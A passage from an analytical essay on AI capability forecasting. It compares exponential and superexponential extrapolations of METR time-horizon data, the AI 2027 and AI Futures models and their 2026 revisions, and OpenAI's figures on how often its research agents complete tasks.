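with t* = T / s and k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − s). For the AI 2027 values, t* is 45 months and k is 6.6, so the modelled horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

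The two forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. This table shows how many months it takes to get from a 15-minute horizon to each of these.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 29 | 45 | 71 |
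| 10 years | 37 | 73 | 168 |

Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential and 10% to subexponential. Jurkovic gave 40% to superexponential, 50% to exponential and 10% to subexponential. Their disagreement about the requirement shifts the forecast by only eight months if growth is superexponential, but by more than two years if it is exponential.

The full model also lets AI speed up research, which shortens long waits more than short ones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the model's median settings give a superhuman coder in January 2027 with superexponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth. The choice of curve moved the date by 20 months, compared with 36 months for the ten-year horizon alone.

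#### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous writer titotal argued that the superexponential curve in these forecasts was an arbitrary choice and fitted METR's earlier data poorly. The formula shows why both objections are reasonable.

The date of divergence, T / s, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With a constant doubling time, starting from one second instead of 15 minutes would delay a ten-year horizon by 44 months. On the 10% curve, the delay would be only five months. The forecast therefore hardly depends on what AI systems can do today. It depends instead on the 10% figure, for which Lifland and Jurkovic had no measurement.

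Extended backward, the curve implies that AI systems reached GPT-2's time horizon about two years before OpenAI released GPT-2. Each doubling on the curve takes 11% longer than the one after it, so the roughly eleven doublings between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet take about eight years. OpenAI released GPT-2 six years before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

Lifland answers that the effect may begin only at long horizons. In notes added to the *Timelines Forecast* page in May 2025, he wrote that the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at longer horizons, and that anyone who starts the model from a much shorter horizon should lower the chance that growth there is already superexponential. This fits the claim that long tasks rely on general agency skills while short ones mostly take specialised knowledge. If that is right, a bad fit to systems with horizons of seconds or minutes isn't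 much of a problem.

The May version of the model started with a lower chance of superexponential growth than before and raised it as the horizon lengthened, which made Lifland's median five months later. Together, the May changes moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months.

This defence, however, undermines one of the original reasons for expecting superexponential growth, which was that horizons had doubled every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer period. That speed-up happened at horizons of minutes to about an hour. If the effect begins only at horizons of days or weeks, something else caused the speed-up, and it is no longer evidence for superexponential growth. Kokotajlo came to a similar view in December 2025, partly because progress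 on other benchmarks had sped up too, but still thought it possible, though unlikely, that the speed-up was the start of the run-up to an infinite horizon.

### Shrinkage in effective compute

In the AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, the time horizon depends on effective compute. The model's Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor describes how the growth in effective compute needed to double the horizon, measured in orders of magnitude, changes from one doubling to the next. If the factor is 1, every doubling needs the same growth. If it is 0.9, each doubling needs 10% less than the last, and if it is above 1, each needs more.

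If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds *a* logits of ability, doubling the horizon takes D′ / *a* tenfold increases. If *a* is constant, the parameter describes how quickly D′ falls. To predict dates, the forecaster also needs to specify how fast effective compute will grow.

Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes 10% less than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 3.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes 40 months. If growth changes after the first year, it takes 68 months at about threefold a year and 26 months at a hundredfold a year. A curve fixed in calendar time would reach infinity after 40 months in all three cases.

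The next table assumes effective compute grows at a steady rate, so the rows differ only in how quickly doublings get easier. Every row starts from Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | One month | One year | 125 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time (0%) | May 2027 | July 2028 | November 2030 | Never |
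| 5% less | April 2027 | March 2028 | July 2029 | October 2032 |
| 10% less | March 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 | June 2029 |
| 15% less | February 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 | April 2028 |
| The same time up to one month, then 10% less | May 2027 | May 2028 | August 2029 | September 2030 |

For a one-month horizon, raising the shrinkage in doubling time from 0% to 15% brings the date forward by only three months. The starting point matters more. With a constant doubling time, starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6, would make the date five months later, and starting from 66 hours, the high end, would make it ten months earlier. For a 125-year horizon, the same increase in shrinkage brings the date forward by nearly three years.

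The last row is a numerical version of Lifland's defence. Its trajectory is exactly exponential until May 2027, so no horizon measured so far could count against it, but it reaches a 125-year horizon 15 months before the steady trend does. Anyone who relies on this row is relying on the argument about skills rather than on METR's chart.

#### How far the parameter moves the forecast

Shrinkage of 10% saves

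T × [n − (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1]

over n doublings. That is about half of the first doubling time over four doublings, but more than six times the first doubling time over 14. At four months per doubling, the saving over 14 doublings is about two years, and at seven months it is more than three and a half.

This helps to explain why people get different answers from the same model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a company's whole coding staff, in 2034 if growth is exponential and Kokotajlo's other settings are unchanged, five years later than with his own choice of curve. If horizons double about every four months, the faster rate seen since 2024, exponential growth produces the Automated Coder in 2030. One user who switched the model to exponential growth got 2042. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the other settings should stay fixed,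 since a forecaster who changes the curve may be interpreting horizons differently and should then reconsider how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, instead of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they call it a huge weakness of extrapolating horizons that people disagree so strongly about superexponential growth, and that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, so an uplift of 1.5 grows to 2, then 3, then 5.

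This replaces a requirement in hours with one closer to what they want to predict. But it still requires choosing a curve, because a constant doubling time for uplift minus one is also an assumption.

### Forecasts and outcomes up to December 2026

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 allows an early check on the AI 2027 forecast, which starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.6 came out just over 11 months after that model.

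| Trend from 15 minutes in February 2025 | 80% horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 46 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| METR's standard estimate for Opus 4.6 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| METR's estimate with a common slope | 1 hour 30 minutes |

AI 2027's starting pace was much closer to the actual result than METR's long-run trend was. It is impossible to tell whether doubling times were also getting shorter, because after a year the two faster curves differ by only 15 minutes, which is less than the difference between METR's two estimates.

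Most forecasters who changed their minds in this period did so because progress was faster than they expected, but some progress was slower than expected. ryan_greenblatt had seen a case for eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but Opus 4.6 only passed that mark six months later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts slightly because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the AI 2027 model predicted. Kokotajlo also thought that benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two.

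Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's November 2026 doubling time is shorter still, at 3.6 months, which is just below Moss's 95% interval for the linear trend (3.7 to 5.1 months). This is only weak evidence against a steady trend, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Moss's three rising trends are all still possible, because their intervals for reaching a one-month horizon start in March 2027 at the earliest.

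Better measurements may not arrive in time to tell the trajectories apart. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its January 2026 suite, and the trajectory in the last row of the table of dates doesn't diverge from the exponential until 167 hours. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have practically given up by 2027, leaving no way to tell a steady exponential from a horizon on its way to infinity.

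#### The November 2026 update

The largest revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, was a response to METR's finding about Anthropic and had little to do with time horizons. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

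The forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

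They used several methods, none of which simply extends a horizon trend:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each point on the ECI adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
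| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method also accounts for automation speeding up later progress. But it relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters haven't worked out why the model was wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because progress was slower in the simulations that passed both filters.

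All of this depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up, which could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a log scale, the share that reproduces the figure of 1.7, AI's contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4. At 1.2, there would be much less reason to abandon the August forecast.

In the doubling-time equation, the update raises r and leaves D′ unchanged. It also reverses part of an earlier correction. In the December 2025 model, the superhuman coder arrived five years later than in AI 2027's, and about two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding. METR's evidence suggests that the assumed speedup was too low. The increase in r was the change that mattered most to these forecasters in 2026, more than whether doublings shrink by 5% or 10%.

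### A different set of tasks

Everything so far extrapolates from METR's tasks or from general measures of AI progress. OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its own staff gave to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), these are the shares that agents completed in March and October 2026 without anyone stepping in, with the logits added here:

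| Human time | March | October | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% (−1.21) | 46% (−0.16) | 1.05 logits |
| 4–8 hours | 13% (−1.90) | 35% (−0.62) | 1.28 logits |

The average gain is 1.16 logits in seven months, or 2.0 a year. The midpoints of the two bands are one doubling apart, so the difference between rows is the slope. It is 0.69 logits per doubling in March and 0.46 in October, an average of 0.58. METR's data give almost exactly the same two figures.

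With a common slope of 0.58, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubles every three and a half months, about as fast as on METR's chart. But in October it was only about two and a half hours, while Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have reached 56 hours by then if it had grown at METR's pace. METR's trend therefore reaches a one-month horizon in March 2027, and OpenAI's reaches it in July 2028.

The four percentages also fit other trajectories. If each month has its own slope, as in METR's standard method, the horizon grows from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, and at that rate the horizon reaches one month in May 2029.

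The longer tasks improved more, which could suggest superexponential growth. If each row keeps gaining logits at its current pace, the two meet in December 2027 at a success rate of 87%, when the slope is zero and the horizon is infinite. But if the October success rate for the longer tasks were 30% instead of 35%, the slope would be the same as in March, and there would be no sign of superexponential growth.

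Ability also differs widely between kinds of work, which the average doesn't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If the two kinds of task are similar in length, this gap of 2.4 logits means the horizon is about 18 times longer for checking on training runs, and at 2.0 logits a year, inference coding is more than a year behind. A company that needs agents to do both kinds of work before it can automate its research has to wait for the slower one.

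The horizon also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. If exactly half of the successes needed help when agents completed 13% of tasks alone, counting the assisted ones raises the success rate to 26%. That is an increase of 0.85 logits, which makes the horizon nearly three times as long.

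We can't determine the growth rate of ability from OpenAI's figures either, because the tasks changed between March and October. As The Rundown AI notes, researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. If that explains a quarter of the gain, ability grew by 1.5 logits a year, and the horizon would double every 4.6 months on a fixed set of tasks with the same common slope. But as researchers came to trust the agents, they may also have delegated harder tasks of the same length, in which case ability grew faster than the success rates suggest.
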